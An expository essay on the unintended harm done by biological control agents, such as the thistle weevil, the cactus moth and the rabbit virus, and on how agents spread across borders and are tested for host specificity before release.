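*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a Eurasian weevil whose larvae feed inside the flower heads of thistles and destroy the seed. Its main target in North America was musk thistle, *Carduus nutans*, a European weed of pastures. The weevil can reduce musk thistle's seed production by more than 90 per cent.

Before the weevil was released in the United States in 1969, entomologists knew that it used thistles other than its target. In Europe it lived on seven of nine species of *Carduus* and on four of 17 species of *Cirsium*, a genus with more than 90 species native to North America. In tests that Louda and colleagues describe, adult weevils confined with one plant species at a time accepted 12 of 16 European thistles. In a separate test of egg-laying, larvae developed fully on all four thistles offered, all of them European and two of them species of *Cirsium*.

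The experimenters tested only one native North American thistle. They offered its leaves to adult weevils, which ate them inconsistently, but did not test whether the weevils would breed in its flower heads. At the time, nobody required them to test native plants.

They had reasons to expect little harm. The weevil generally preferred musk thistle, more of its larvae died on *Cirsium*, and the adults that emerged from *Cirsium* were about 10 per cent smaller than their parents. The native thistles also grew sparsely. Some ranchers, who had little use for any thistles, even saw possible damage to the native ones as a bonus.

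The weevil was soon breeding on native thistles. In California, biologists found it on 17 species, 57 per cent of those they sampled, and three of the 17 were rare. Some weevils from native thistles were larger than those from *Carduus*, the opposite of what the tests had suggested. By 2001 the weevil had used 22 native thistle species as hosts across the continent.

The best evidence of harm comes from the sand prairies of Nebraska, where ecologists were already studying Platte thistle (*Cirsium canescens*) before the weevil arrived. Their experiments had shown that native insects limited the number of seedlings and the density of the population by eating the thistle's flowers and seeds, so losing more seed was likely to reduce its numbers. The weevil had reached the sites by 1993, although no foreign thistles grew there. By 1996 it had reduced seed production by a further 85.9 per cent,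 and the density of thistles in the study plots then fell sharply. A native fly that breeds in the same flower heads also became scarcer.

Ecologists have also estimated the long-term effect with population models, which use the survival, growth and seed production of plants at different life stages to calculate whether each generation replaces itself. Hinz and colleagues report that the models predict lower population growth and a shorter time to extinction for Platte thistle and for Pitcher's thistle, which is listed as threatened in the United States and Canada. *Larinus* is predicted to have the same effect on Pitcher's thistle. These are forecasts, and neither plant is extinct, but the decline in Nebraska was measured before and after the weevil arrived. Very few other biological control cases have measurements from both periods.

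The US Department of Agriculture kept the weevil on its list of insects approved in advance for movement between states until August 2000, more than 30 years after the first release.

### The gypsy moth fly

*Compsilura concinnata* is a European fly that parasitises caterpillars. From 1906, American entomologists released it against the gypsy moth and the browntail moth, two European pests of trees. The gypsy moth has one generation a year and the fly has several, so most generations of the fly need another host. The fly now has more than 200 known hosts.

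Early entomologists knew about *Compsilura*'s broad diet and thought it would help the fly to spread ahead of the gypsy moth and perhaps slow its advance. In 1915 the Department of Agriculture began a 15-year survey of the native insects that its imported parasitoids were using as hosts, and reared more than 300,000 caterpillars collected in the field. *Compsilura* attacked 67 per cent of the 164 well-sampled species of larger moths and butterflies. Among the 59 most thoroughly sampled species, the share was 91.5 per cent. More sampling evidently revealed more hosts, so 67 per cent is probably an underestimate. Releases nevertheless continued until 1986.

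In the 1950s several giant silk moths of the northeastern United States appeared to decline steeply. Most have since returned to their former range, but reportedly in lower numbers, and two related species seem to have vanished from the region. To test whether the fly could be responsible, Boettner and colleagues put laboratory-reared caterpillars out in Massachusetts. Louda and colleagues report that the fly killed 81 per cent of the cecropia moth caterpillars and 67.5 per cent of the promethea moth caterpillars. It also emerged from 36 per cent of the wild buck moth caterpillars that Boettner's team collected. The true rates may be higher, because these studies left out the last caterpillar stages.

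A moth lays many eggs and most of its caterpillars die before adulthood, so if the fly kills caterpillars that birds or disease would otherwise have killed, the number of adult moths may hardly change. Habitat loss and spraying against the gypsy moth could also have contributed to the declines. Louda and colleagues thought the fly was clearly a persistent and substantial cause of death, but they wanted more research on its effect on populations, particularly since all three moths had survived 95 years of attack. Hajek and colleagues later stated that the fly has demonstrably reduced the populations of some of its native hosts.

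The fly harmed silk moths while providing only a modest benefit against its main target, the gypsy moth. It killed some gypsy moth caterpillars, but the species remained a serious pest. Hajek and colleagues do credit the fly with controlling the browntail moth.

### The rosy wolfsnail and the cane toad

The rosy wolfsnail, *Euglandina rosea*, is a snail from the southeastern United States that tracks other snails by their slime trails and eats them. Hawaii released it in 1955 to control the giant African snail, a crop pest, and other Pacific islands later did the same. There is little evidence that it controlled the pest.

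The wolfsnail helped drive several of Hawaii's native land snails, which had evolved without a predator like it, to extinction. Rats, shell collectors and forest clearing had already reduced many of these snails, so the wolfsnail's share of the harm is hard to measure. The evidence is clearer on Moorea, in French Polynesia. After the wolfsnail was released there in 1977, native *Partula* tree snails disappeared from one area after another as it spread. Within about ten years, biologists could no longer find any of the island's seven *Partula* species in the wild, although a few survivors turned up later.

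Australia released the cane toad, *Rhinella marina*, in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles whose grubs damage sugar cane. It did little to control the beetles and has since spread across much of northern Australia. The toad eats almost any small animal it can swallow, but it does most of its damage by poisoning predators that try to eat it, which no one could have predicted from even a complete list of its prey. Its skin glands contain a strong poison that kills native predators such as quolls (carnivorous marsupials), monitor lizards and some snakes when they bite it. Their numbers can collapse when toads arrive, though some populations have later recovered as the animals came to avoid toads.

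Hajek and colleagues call the effects of the snail and the toad catastrophic. But they know of no insect or other arthropod predator released for biological control that has had a measured effect on non-target prey closely related to its target. The snail and the toad are therefore poor guides to what a ladybird or a predatory mite is likely to do.

### Attack without a decline

The houndstongue weevil, *Mogulones crucifer*, and *Rhinocyllus* are both European weevils that North American agencies released against pasture weeds, and both attacked native relatives of those weeds. *Mogulones* caused only spillover, which did not push the native wildflower below replacement level, whereas *Rhinocyllus* could breed on Platte thistle in prairie that had no foreign thistles and destroyed seed that the population needed to maintain its numbers.

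Hinz and colleagues know of no spillover that has reduced a non-target population. This is limited reassurance, because they record 58 cases of spillover but cite population studies of only two agents, *Mogulones* and a beetle released against leafy spurge. Louda and colleagues explain that, in theory, an agent can remain abundant by feeding on a common target while it drives a rarer host towards extinction. This danger to native species is greatest when the agent is ineffective, because a target that suffers little harm continues to support large numbers of the agent.

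### Do generalists cause the worst harm?

Louda and colleagues advise against releasing generalists, and several of the worst cases support this advice. Of the seven agents that meet the strict rule for direct harm, five have broad diets: the mongoose, the mosquitofish, the toad, the wolfsnail and *Compsilura*. When one prey species becomes rare, a specialist that depends on it becomes rare too, which reduces predation on that species. A generalist can maintain its numbers by eating other prey and continue killing the rare species.

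The weed agents do not fit this pattern. The four in Suckling and Sforza's "significant" category feed mainly on thistles or cacti, and they did their serious damage to plants in the same genus as their targets. Neither review lists any of the broad feeders released against lantana as a threat to a plant population. However, people have released few generalists against weeds, and "specialist" is a relative term. *Rhinocyllus* is a specialist compared with a toad, but it had dozens of potential hosts in North America.

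Some ecologists have proposed that the most dangerous agents are near-specialists, rather than those with the broadest diets. On this view, an agent that accepts a few relatives of its target can build up large numbers on the target and then attack those relatives heavily. A perfect specialist can attack only its target, while a very broad feeder spreads its attacks over so many species that none of them suffers much.

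Two parasitoids of the cabbage white butterfly fit the first part of this argument. *Cotesia rubecula* attacks almost nothing else and has no known serious effect on native butterflies. Its relative *Cotesia glomerata* also attacks a native white butterfly and may have contributed to that butterfly's disappearance from parts of New England. The evidence on species that attack many kinds of prey comes mainly from a Chinese praying mantis and a European ground beetle, both of which reached North America by accident. They affect many species there, mostly weakly.

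The argument rests on nine hand-picked insects, too few to establish a general relationship. One of them, *Compsilura*, is a counterexample because it has a broad diet and did severe harm. The sample also leaves out the mongoose, the toad and the wolfsnail, which provide much of the evidence against broad feeders. Even *Rhinocyllus*, the leading example of a dangerous near-specialist, does not fit the proposed mechanism well. That mechanism requires large numbers of weevils to build up on musk thistle and spill over onto native plants, but the best-documented damage occurred where there was no musk thistle.

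A statistical study of many agents would be more convincing than chosen cases, but the data are poor. For 50 of the 87 foreign insects released against insect pests in the continental United States, there is no information about non-target effects. An ecologist modelled the records of all 87 and found that host specificity was among the most important predictors of success against the pest. The important predictors of non-target effects included the sex ratio of the agent's offspring and whether the agent had native natural enemies. It is hard to see why either should matter more than diet, and with so much information missing, these results may partly reflect which agents biologists had studied most closely. The model also counted any documented attack on a native host, prey species or natural enemy, however slight, so the results don't identify which agents do severe harm.

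Two closely related wasps allow a more informative comparison, because both are parasitoids of weevils and biologists surveyed the effects of both in New Zealand. Louda and colleagues report that *Microctonus aethiopoides*, which has the broader diet, parasitised 16 of 48 weevil species in the field, while *Microctonus hyperodae* parasitised three. Among the non-target species that each wasp attacked, average parasitism was 23 per cent for *aethiopoides* and 2 per cent for *hyperodae*. Supporters of the near-specialist argument could reply that neither wasp is a true generalist, so the comparison doesn't show what very broad feeders do. That is fair, but anyone who uses their argument to justify releasing a broad feeder then has evidence from little more than a mantis and a ground beetle.

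## How often do agents spread beyond the place of release?

About one in seven agents released against weeds has spread to a country that never released it, and about a fifth of those that spread have attacked native or useful plants. An agent with a narrow diet can be harmless in one country and destructive in another because the two countries have different species it can eat.

### Agents that crossed borders

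Hinz and colleagues found that 67 of the 457 weed agents released up to 2008 (14.7 per cent) had reached other countries, either naturally or because people moved them by accident. An agent has to establish before it can spread, so if about seven in ten of the 457 established, roughly one in five of those reached another country this way.

Fourteen of the 67 agents (20.9 per cent) attacked non-target plants after spreading, and eight of the 14 also did so in the country of release. The other six had no record of non-target attack in the country of release, so the lack of such a record is imperfect evidence that an agent will be safe in neighbouring countries. It is fairer to compare the 20.9 per cent with the roughly 18 per cent of established agents that attacked non-target plants than with the 13.1 per cent for all weed agents. With only 67 agents, the difference of about three percentage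 points could easily be chance.

Hinz and colleagues set aside another 19 agents that nobody had released anywhere before they arrived in a country by accident. People then distributed them on purpose. Three of the 19 attacked non-target plants.

All these counts depend on national borders, which have little to do with biology. Hinz and colleagues took their records of spread from the world catalogue of weed agents. Its online edition, *Biological Control of Weeds: A World Catalogue* (Winston, Day and colleagues, 2020), lists unintentional spread only when an agent enters a country where nobody deliberately released it. It would therefore omit a beetle's spread across half of the United States but include its spread from India into Nepal. *Biocontrol without borders* (Pratt and Center, 2011) mentions a fly that made that crossing. India released it in 1963 against an invasive shrub, and it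 has since reached Nepal and China.

The count also does not distinguish between an agent that reached one new country and one that reached ten. It misses arrivals that nobody noticed and covers only weed agents. Agents released against insects also spread. California introduced the wasp *Aphytis lepidosaphes* against a scale insect in 1948 and 1949, and biologists later found it in Florida, Hawaii, Puerto Rico, El Salvador, Argentina, Turkey, Israel and Australia, none of which had released it.

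### How agents travel

Pratt and Center tested the assumption that agents stay where people put them. The Australian tree *Melaleuca quinquenervia* has invaded the wetlands of southern Florida. To control it, biologists released a weevil in 1997 and a sap-sucking psyllid in 2002. Between 2001 and 2008, they distributed 3.3 million of these insects to 407 locations in the state. From 2005 to 2011, Pratt, Center and their collaborators searched melaleuca trees in 13 other places where nobody had released either insect.

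The psyllid was found in Puerto Rico, 1,665 kilometres from Florida, and in Los Angeles, more than 3,500 kilometres away. The weevil was found on New Providence in the Bahamas. Neither insect was found in Cuba, or on Grand Bahama or Andros, which are both closer to Florida than New Providence is.

Places with more direct flights from southern Florida were more likely to have the insects (P = 0.03), but distance from Florida made no difference. New Providence received about 14,000 of these flights a year, Grand Bahama about 5,500 and Andros about 560. The weevils on New Providence were within four kilometres of Nassau's airport, and the psyllids in Los Angeles were about five kilometres from that city's airport.

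Three colonised places are very few for a statistical test, and the team searched several of the others only once or twice. The Los Angeles psyllids may also have come straight from Australia, which would leave only two islands to support the case for air travel. Genetic tests could help to settle where they came from. Busy airports also tend to be near busy ports and plant nurseries, so the link with flights may reflect trade in general. But insects flying across open sea would not easily explain the pattern, since they would have had to pass over the nearer islands.

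Some land managers in the Bahamas and Puerto Rico welcomed the arrivals as free help against an invasive tree. In California, where melaleuca is an ornamental street tree and not considered invasive, the psyllid was a nuisance. It did not threaten native plants in any of these places, because the Florida programme had considered the plants of nearby Caribbean islands as well as Florida's and had insisted on agents that fed only within the genus *Melaleuca*, which has no native species in the Americas.

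Pratt and Center conclude that trade and tourism have made historic barriers "irrelevant" to stopping the spread of agents. In their own data, though, ten of the 13 places still had neither insect at the last check. Even so, a barrier that only delays an agent gives little protection when nobody can recall the agent afterwards.

### The cactus moth

The cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, comes from Argentina and neighbouring countries. The female lays a stack of eggs that looks like a cactus spine. The caterpillars tunnel into a prickly pear (*Opuntia*) pad, hollow it out, and move on to the next.

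Australia imported the moth from Argentina in 1925 to control American prickly pears that had overrun farmland in the east. According to Pratt and Center, it cleared nearly 24 million hectares, with help from cochineal insects, which also feed on the plants. Australia has no native prickly pears, so a moth that eats many species of *Opuntia* was effectively a specialist there.

South Africa, Hawaii and Mauritius copied the project, and they had no native prickly pears to lose either. But in 1957 the moth was released on the Caribbean island of Nevis, where the prickly pears were native plants that had become weeds on grazing land. Several other islands then released it too. Unlike Australia's release, these put the moth within reach of the continent with the most species of prickly pear. By the 1980s it had also reached Cuba, Hispaniola and the Bahamas, apparently without anyone releasing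 it there.

In 1989 biologists found the moth in the Florida Keys. *South American Cactus Moth*, from the US Department of Agriculture's plant health agency (APHIS), gives two possible routes. The moth may have spread from island to island, or it may have come in nursery plants. Inspectors had intercepted *Cactoblastis* in such plants as early as 1981. Both explanations may be right, since a genetic study cited in Don't Move Firewood's *Cactus Moth* concluded that the moth had probably entered the country more than once.

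The moth then spread north to coastal South Carolina and west along the Gulf of Mexico, reaching Louisiana by 2009 and Texas by 2017. In some parts of Florida it has attacked 75 per cent of prickly pears, and small plants are the most likely to die. Three of the species at risk are on Florida's list of endangered or threatened plants.

The moth could do much more harm further west, where the deserts of the United States and Mexico have 114 native species of *Opuntia*. About 80 of these have the flat pads that the moth prefers. In Mexico prickly pears are also a crop, worth more than $200 million in 2022.

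The moth's south-west advance through Texas slowed from about 46 kilometres a year between 2017 and 2020 to about 7.5 kilometres a year over the next three years, and nobody is sure why. Severe winter storms killed both moths and cacti. Native wasps and flies that parasitise local cactus moths may also have started attacking the new species, though no one has tested this. The moth may speed up again, because prickly pears are denser and winters are warmer further south.

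Mexico has removed the moth twice. It had set up a network of traps in 2002, and *Successful Area-Wide Programme that Eradicated Outbreaks of the Invasive Cactus Moth* reports that they detected the moth on two islands off Yucatán, Isla Mujeres in August 2006 and Isla Contoy in May 2007. Teams destroyed infested plants and released sterile males so that wild females would lay infertile eggs. Mexico's plant health authority still considered the pest eradicated in 2024, according to *Cactoblastis cactorum (CACTCA)*, a page kept by EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean. So people can sometimes remove an unwanted agent, provided they catch it early, on a small island, and are willing to pay.

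The United States used the same methods along a much longer front and failed to stop the moth. APHIS gave up regional control as its budget fell after 2010 and turned to finding a biological control agent for the moth, which had itself been released as one. The candidate is *Apanteles opuntiarum*, a parasitic wasp that in Argentina attacks only this moth and one close relative. As of 2025, the petition to release the wasp was still awaiting approval. In July of that year, APHIS listed six states under quarantine for the moth, not including Texas.

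### Does the cactus moth count as a failure?

Hoddle (2004), in *The Strength of Biological Control in the Battle against Invasive Pests*, argues that the moth should not count as a biological control agent in North America, because nobody released it there to control cacti. Hoddle adds that its attacks on native prickly pears were unsurprising, since these plants were within its known host range. But Hoddle accepts that the moth would probably not feature in the debate if other countries had not used it as an agent. That seems to concede the main point, that people released an agent and the release probably led to the harm.

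Suckling and Sforza count the moth, but not among the agents that people deliberately introduced where they did harm. This contradicts their own results, which list major damage to two species of prickly pear, and moderate damage to a third, on Nevis and St Kitts, where people released the moth on purpose. They may have been thinking only of Florida, where they class its arrival as accidental. Or they may have excluded it because some of the damaged plants were also targets. They list *Opuntia stricta*, for example, as both a target and a damaged non-target.

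Hinz and colleagues, who exclude the moth from their own count, accept that the Caribbean governments acted legally in releasing it. But they write that, in hindsight, it should never have been released there, because its spread to the United States was foreseeable and using foreign insects against native plants is unwise.

These authors largely agree about what the moth did but disagree about whom to hold responsible. Hoddle is right that the case is weak evidence against host-specificity testing, since nobody misjudged what the moth would eat. But a government deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how often releases lead to serious harm anywhere, and for that purpose the moth should be counted. Hinz and colleagues found two agents in 457 that could reduce a non-target population. Including the moth would raise the number to three, or from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent.

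### The Asian ladybird

The ladybird *Harmonia axyridis* spread partly through commerce. Hajek and colleagues describe how sales of natural enemies grew with the greenhouse industry in Europe and North America between 1985 and 2000. Growers released most of these agents indoors, but some escaped and established populations outside.

Producers in Europe were selling *Harmonia* by the mid-1990s, and growers used it outdoors as well as in greenhouses. Within a few years it was breeding in the wild in several countries. It reached Britain in 2004, although nobody had released it there.

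The greenhouse explanation is incomplete. Government entomologists in the United States had been releasing the ladybird outdoors since 1916, but no lasting population was found until 1988, in Louisiana. Some biologists suspect that those beetles arrived by ship. By comparing wild populations worldwide, geneticists later traced the invasions of Europe, South America and South Africa mainly to the population in eastern North America. In Europe, the invaders had also interbred with the strain that producers sold. An agent that establishes itself in one country can therefore spread from there to several others, including countries that never bought it.

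A rate of spread is hard to calculate for agents that growers buy. Companies sell more than 230 species of invertebrate for augmentative control, and growers release some by the million every year. A single figure for the share of species that escaped would hide enormous differences in how many chances each species had to escape.

### The rabbit virus

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus escaped while scientists were still testing it. In 1991 the Australian government imported the virus to a secure laboratory to find out whether it would be a safe way to control European rabbits, which are among the country's worst pests. In March 1995 scientists began a trial in fenced pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the coast of South Australia, to see how the disease spread in more natural conditions.

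By late September the virus had escaped the pens, and in October it appeared on the mainland, including at sites hundreds of kilometres inland. Investigators thought flies had probably carried it. Attempts to contain the outbreak failed, and in some dry areas the disease killed more than 90 per cent of the rabbits. The government approved the virus as a biological control agent in 1996, when it was already established.

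The virus attacked its target and is not known to have made any native Australian animal ill, so many farmers and conservationists were pleased. But the trial was meant to inform a decision about whether to release the virus, and it escaped before people could decide. The fences and the strip of sea would have contained rabbits but did little to stop flies.

New Zealand's government considered the same virus and refused permission to import it in July 1997. Within weeks, farmers had smuggled it in and were spreading it themselves, and the government soon gave up trying to stop them. Once an agent is available in one country, people in a neighbouring country may bring it in deliberately, even if the wind does not carry it there.

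### The tamarisk beetle

Tamarisks are Eurasian shrubs that have taken over many riverbanks in the western United States. In 2001 the Department of Agriculture and its partners released a leaf beetle from China and Kazakhstan, now called *Diorhabda carinulata*, to control them. But an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, nests in tamarisk where the native willows have gone, and it would lose its cover if the beetle stripped the leaves during the nesting season.

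Officials therefore kept releases at least 200 miles from places where flycatchers nested in tamarisk. They also had a biological reason to think the beetle would stay in the north. It stops breeding and goes dormant for the winter when the days get too short. South of about 38 degrees latitude, even midsummer days were too short, so beetles there went dormant in the middle of summer and were likely to run out of stored food before spring.

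This constraint weakened because the beetle evolved, though its diet did not change. In the south, beetles that kept breeding on slightly shorter days left more offspring. Seven years after the releases, entomologists sampled four populations and found that the day length at which half the beetles went dormant had fallen, most of all in the south. At one site the change gave the beetles 16 more days of breeding.

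People also helped the beetles spread. In 2006 they took beetles from further north in Utah and released them near St George, on the Virgin River, close to nesting flycatchers. By 2008 the beetles were defoliating tamarisk where the birds bred. Conservation groups sued the following year, and in June 2010 the department ended its release programme in 13 states and stopped issuing permits to move the beetle between states. Beetles already in the wild continued to spread through Arizona. A count of agents that crossed national borders would miss all of this movement between states.

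### What one country owes its neighbours

A government that approves a release usually weighs the benefits to its own farmers and landscapes. Some of the risk falls on neighbouring countries, which may have different native plants and no say in the decision. For example, the cactus moth was released on Nevis to improve grazing, and Mexico now has to protect its prickly pear crop and dozens of native cactus species from it.

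The main international rule is ISPM 3, a standard under the International Plant Protection Convention, which is a treaty on plant pests. Hajek and colleagues explain that it covers the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents and calls for a risk assessment. The 168 member countries are expected to follow it unless their own laws are at least as strict. It also encourages authorities to give neighbouring countries details of any intended release that may affect them, but this does not give those countries a veto.

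Some regions go further. The United States and Canada began reviewing each other's proposed weed agents informally in 1962. In 1971 the American reviewers started asking both Canada and Mexico for formal comments, because an introduced organism "recognizes no political boundaries". The members of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, require biological control programmes to consider risks to the other countries in the region. The European Union has largely left regulation to each member state, even though the continent's countries are small and have few barriers between them.

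Hoddle correctly cites the North American arrangement as evidence that biologists already assess the risk of agents crossing borders. But the arrangement would not have stopped the cactus moth, because it began after 1957 and does not cover the Caribbean governments that released the moth. Pratt and Center propose including those governments in the consultations. Agents also cross borders between countries that do consult. For example, the houndstongue weevil has moved south from Canada into the United States, where it may feed on native relatives of its target.

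It is safer to assume that an agent will eventually reach every place where it could live, and to test it on the plants that grow there. Australian regulators applied similar reasoning to a flea beetle proposed for use against blue heliotrope, a South American weed. The beetle could also feed on native Australian plants that grew outside the weed's current range. Its supporters expected geographical barriers to keep it away from those plants, but the regulators doubted that the barriers would hold and refused the release.

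## How is an agent tested before release?

Nobody can test an agent on every species it might meet, so researchers test a sample and use the results to predict how it will treat the rest. For a weed agent in the United States, they survey the weed's enemies in its native range, choose test plants, run trials in quarantine and sometimes in open fields abroad, and then petition the government for a permit. Testing and permitting together can take between three and 15 years and cost $1 million to $2 million, according to Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?*

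### Surveys in the native range

Earleaf acacia, a tree from northern Australia and nearby countries, is crowding out native vegetation in Florida. *Phylogenetics informs host range testing for Acacia auriculiformis in Florida* reports that several years of surveys in Australia found 89 possible agents, 76 of them moths or butterflies. Researchers have begun testing a leaf beetle and a gall wasp. Both insects seem to have narrow diets, since the beetle's genus feeds mainly on acacias and nearly all of the wasp's close relatives make their galls on Australian acacias.

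Many searches fail to find a useful agent. *Implications of the changing phylogenetic relationships of Acacia s.l.* (Taylor and Dhileepan, 2019) describes Australia's search for agents against prickly acacia, a thorny tree that has invaded more than seven million hectares of grassland in western Queensland. Surveys in Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa led to the release of six agents, but only two established, and neither controls the main inland infestations. Researchers then imported four insects from India, but each was either not specific enough to the weed or could not be established. They have since turned to Ethiopia and Senegal, which they chose based on the weed's genetics and on climate.

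### Choosing the test plants

Early test lists consisted of crops and ornamentals. If an insect refused them all, it was safe for farmers, but researchers still didn't know which other plants it would eat. In 1974 the entomologist A. J. Wapshere proposed the centrifugal phylogenetic method, in which researchers start with the target weed's closest relatives and work outwards, through other members of its genus and family, to more distant plants. Plant-eating insects often recognise their hosts by chemicals that related plants share, so an agent that refuses everything beyond a certain degree of relatedness will probably also refuse untested plants that are even more distantly related. Wapshere's lists also included some unrelated "safeguard" species.

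iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol* explains that American rules in the 1940s required tests only on economically important crops, and that the Endangered Species Act of 1973 extended the concern to native plants. Testing practice changed more slowly. Hinz and colleagues found that between 1961 and 1990 the weed's relatives on test lists usually came from its native area. Plants native to the receiving country became common on the lists only from about 1990, two decades after the thistle weevil's release in the United States.

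Wapshere's method relied on botanical groups based largely on similarities between plants, which do not always reflect common ancestry. Botanists have since used DNA sequencing to redraw many of these groups. When Australia began its work on prickly acacia in 1980, they placed the weed in *Acacia*, a genus with more than 1,000 species native to Australia. They have now moved it to *Vachellia*, a genus more closely related to several small groups of shrubs than to Australia's acacias. Taylor and Dhileepan's revised list has 46 species, including five of *Vachellia* and six from those shrub groups.

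The test list still includes 26 acacias. Taylor and Dhileepan attribute its length to regulators, who are slower to accept new science. But a regulator could reasonably reply that acacias are important enough in Australia to justify testing for even a small risk to them.

### A test list for one weed

For earleaf acacia, researchers compared a single gene in 126 samples from the legume family and built an evolutionary tree from the differences. They measured each plant's distance from the weed by adding up the branch lengths between them, which represent genetic change. Two of the closest plants, at 0.0141 and 0.0142, are on Florida's list of threatened and endangered species. The nearest member of the large subfamily that includes peas and beans was at 0.0562.

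The resulting list has 33 species. Fifteen belong to the weed's own group and nine to the wider group that contains it. The other nine are commercial relatives of peas and beans, which are unlikely hosts but too valuable to leave out. The researchers also named 30 reserve species in case regulators ask for more.

Most of these plants were already on a list that the researchers drew up using Wapshere's method and sent to federal reviewers in 2019. The new list adds several Florida natives that are close relatives of the weed. The old list probably omitted them because they are not rare. Adding them is a sensible correction, because a plant's rarity does not affect whether an insect can eat it.

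The distances look more precise than they are. The researchers used a stretch of DNA 632 letters long, so one changed letter adds roughly 0.0016, and the gap of 0.0001 between the two rare plants is not meaningful. They decided not to test the pea relative at 0.0562, which grows in Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, partly because agents were unlikely to reach those islands naturally. That argument is weak, because Pratt and Center found the melaleuca psyllid in Puerto Rico. The researchers' better reason was that earleaf acacia does not grow on those islands.

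Distantly related plants sometimes evolve similar compounds, so relatedness is also an imperfect guide to a plant's chemistry. For one approved weed-control agent, a plant's scent predicted egg-laying better than its place on the family tree did.

Regulators often care most about endangered plants, which are also often the hardest to test. Researchers need permits to collect them and may then fail to grow them to the right stage, so they often test a more common relative instead. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* (Park, 2024) describes an alternative for a seed-feeding weevil proposed for controlling houndstongue. Female weevils walked into a Y-shaped tube and chose between two arms by the scent and sight of flowering stems. When one arm offered houndstongue and the other offered one of five rare native relatives, almost every weevil chose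 houndstongue. When one arm offered a rare plant and the other was empty, the weevils tended to choose the empty arm.

This is good evidence that the weevil would not seek out the rare plants. But each trial lasted at most five minutes and involved no feeding or egg-laying, so the trials cannot rule out damage by weevils that land on a rare plant by chance.

### Tests in quarantine

In a no-choice test, the insect has only one plant species available. The strictest version is the starvation test, in which researchers put newly hatched larvae on a test plant and count how many reach adulthood. Paynter's *To release or not to release?* rates these tests as almost 100 per cent reliable at finding an agent's fundamental host range, meaning every plant it can use.

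Cage tests usually overstate which plants an insect will use in the field. A wild insect has to find a plant by sight and smell, and can fly away from one it does not like. In a cage, researchers place the insect with the plant and it cannot leave. In starvation tests, larvae of the ragwort flea beetle could develop on a native New Zealand relative of ragwort. New Zealand released the beetle in 1983 anyway, and Paynter reports no attack on the native plant in the field. If regulators had relied on the starvation test alone, they would have blocked a very successful programme.

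Researchers can also give adult females a single plant and count the eggs they lay. This egg-laying test shows whether females accept the plant, while the starvation test shows whether the plant can feed their young. A plant can support the agent in the field only if both are true, so either test alone can give a false alarm.

Choice tests put the insect in a cage with the target plant and one or more others to measure which it prefers. They are meant to be more natural, but they can understate the risk because an insect may ignore its second choice while its first is present, and in the field the first may be missing. In New Zealand, the broom seed beetle laid all its eggs on broom in choice tests but later attacked a related shrub. The shrub flowers before broom, when beetles coming out of hibernation have no broom flowers to use.

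Some programmes run the tests in sequence. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, did this with a beetle proposed for controlling Japanese honeysuckle. The larvae live inside stems and cannot move to another plant, so they can eat only the plant on which their mother lays her eggs. Researchers therefore tested egg-laying first, and then tested larvae only on the species where beetles had laid eggs. In one experiment, each of six cages held four or six adult beetles and cut stems of honeysuckle and eight other species.

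Testing in this order saves a lot of work, but an error at the first stage carries over to the second. If females avoided a plant only because honeysuckle was beside it, nobody would test the larvae on that plant and find that they could grow there.

None of these tests shows whether an agent could maintain a population on a plant. To find out, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, keeps some insects on a single test plant for several generations. Sometimes the population crashes, which suggests that the plant could not sustain it. But the insects can also adapt to the plant during the test. Entomologists reared a moth, proposed as a control for Brazilian peppertree, on a native sumac for several generations, and it became better at living on sumac. Concern about such adaptation led to the moth's rejection, although wild moths might never have lived on sumac alone for that long.

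### Tests in the open field

In open-field trials, researchers plant the test species outdoors, without cages, in the agent's native range and watch which plants the agent attacks. An attack is strong evidence of risk, and CSIRO treats damage and egg-laying in such a trial as a sign that an insect is too risky to release.

When an agent does not attack a species in a test, the result is harder to interpret, because it may depend on how much of the target is nearby. In China, researchers tested whether a beetle that eats ragweed would lay eggs on sunflowers. They found no eggs on the sunflowers when the two plants grew in alternating rings. When ragweed filled a central square with sunflowers around it, the sunflowers received 0.1 per cent of the eggs. In a third layout, they removed the ragweed partway through, and the share rose to 3 per cent.

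The third layout imitates what happens when an agent succeeds and its target disappears. Researchers used a similar design to test four insects proposed for controlling blue heliotrope in Australia. All four settled on the plot while the weed was there. After the researchers removed it, two left quickly and a third stayed for several days on another plant, feeding a little. The fourth soon colonised a non-target plant, which an ordinary choice test would not have shown.

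Another design surrounds a few target plants with many test plants. Researchers put a weevil proposed for controlling yellow starthistle on a row of the weed, with four rows of safflower, an oil crop, on each side. The weevil infested 54 per cent of the starthistle plants and none of the 1,021 safflower plants. If its true attack rate on safflower had been 0.3 per cent, the chance of every safflower plant escaping would have been only about one in 20. That calculation treats each plant as an independent trial, but the plants shared one site and one set of weevils.

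Open-field trials are also expensive and often impossible. The country hosting the trial may not let researchers grow a foreign plant, or the plant may not thrive there. The target is often scarce in its native range. And a seed-feeding insect will ignore a test plant that flowers at the wrong time, even if it could use the seeds.

### How well must an agent do on a plant to attack it?

Because starvation tests give so many false alarms, Paynter and colleagues in New Zealand published a method in 2015 for predicting which plants an agent will actually attack, among those it can eat. For each test plant, they divide the agent's performance by its performance on the target weed. If 20 per cent of larvae survive on the test plant and 80 per cent on the weed, the relative survival score is 0.25. They calculate an egg-laying score in the same way, from the number of eggs on each plant. They then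 multiply the two scores, so 0.5 for survival and 0.1 for egg-laying give a combined score of 0.05.

They checked these scores against the field record of 23 agents already released in New Zealand. The data covered 38 pairs, each made up of an agent and a plant it could develop on in the laboratory. For each pair, they used field surveys or published records to establish whether the agent attacked the plant after release.

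| Laboratory score | Lowest score of any plant attacked | Lowest score of any plant that could sustain the agent without the weed |
|---|---|---|
| Larval survival, no choice | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Egg-laying, no choice | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Egg-laying, choice | 0.06 | No significant relationship |
| Survival multiplied by no-choice egg-laying | 0.33 | 0.57 |

No agent attacked a plant with a combined score below 0.33, and attack became likely above that score. Choice tests gave no useful threshold because agents attacked some plants they had almost ignored in the cage. The lowest choice scores among attacked plants came from two seed-feeders, the broom seed beetle and the gorse pod moth. Without seed-feeders, the lowest score is 0.57. Seed-feeders often emerge when the target has no flowers or pods, which is a good biological reason to exclude them, but the researchers had already seen that these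 cases did not fit the pattern.

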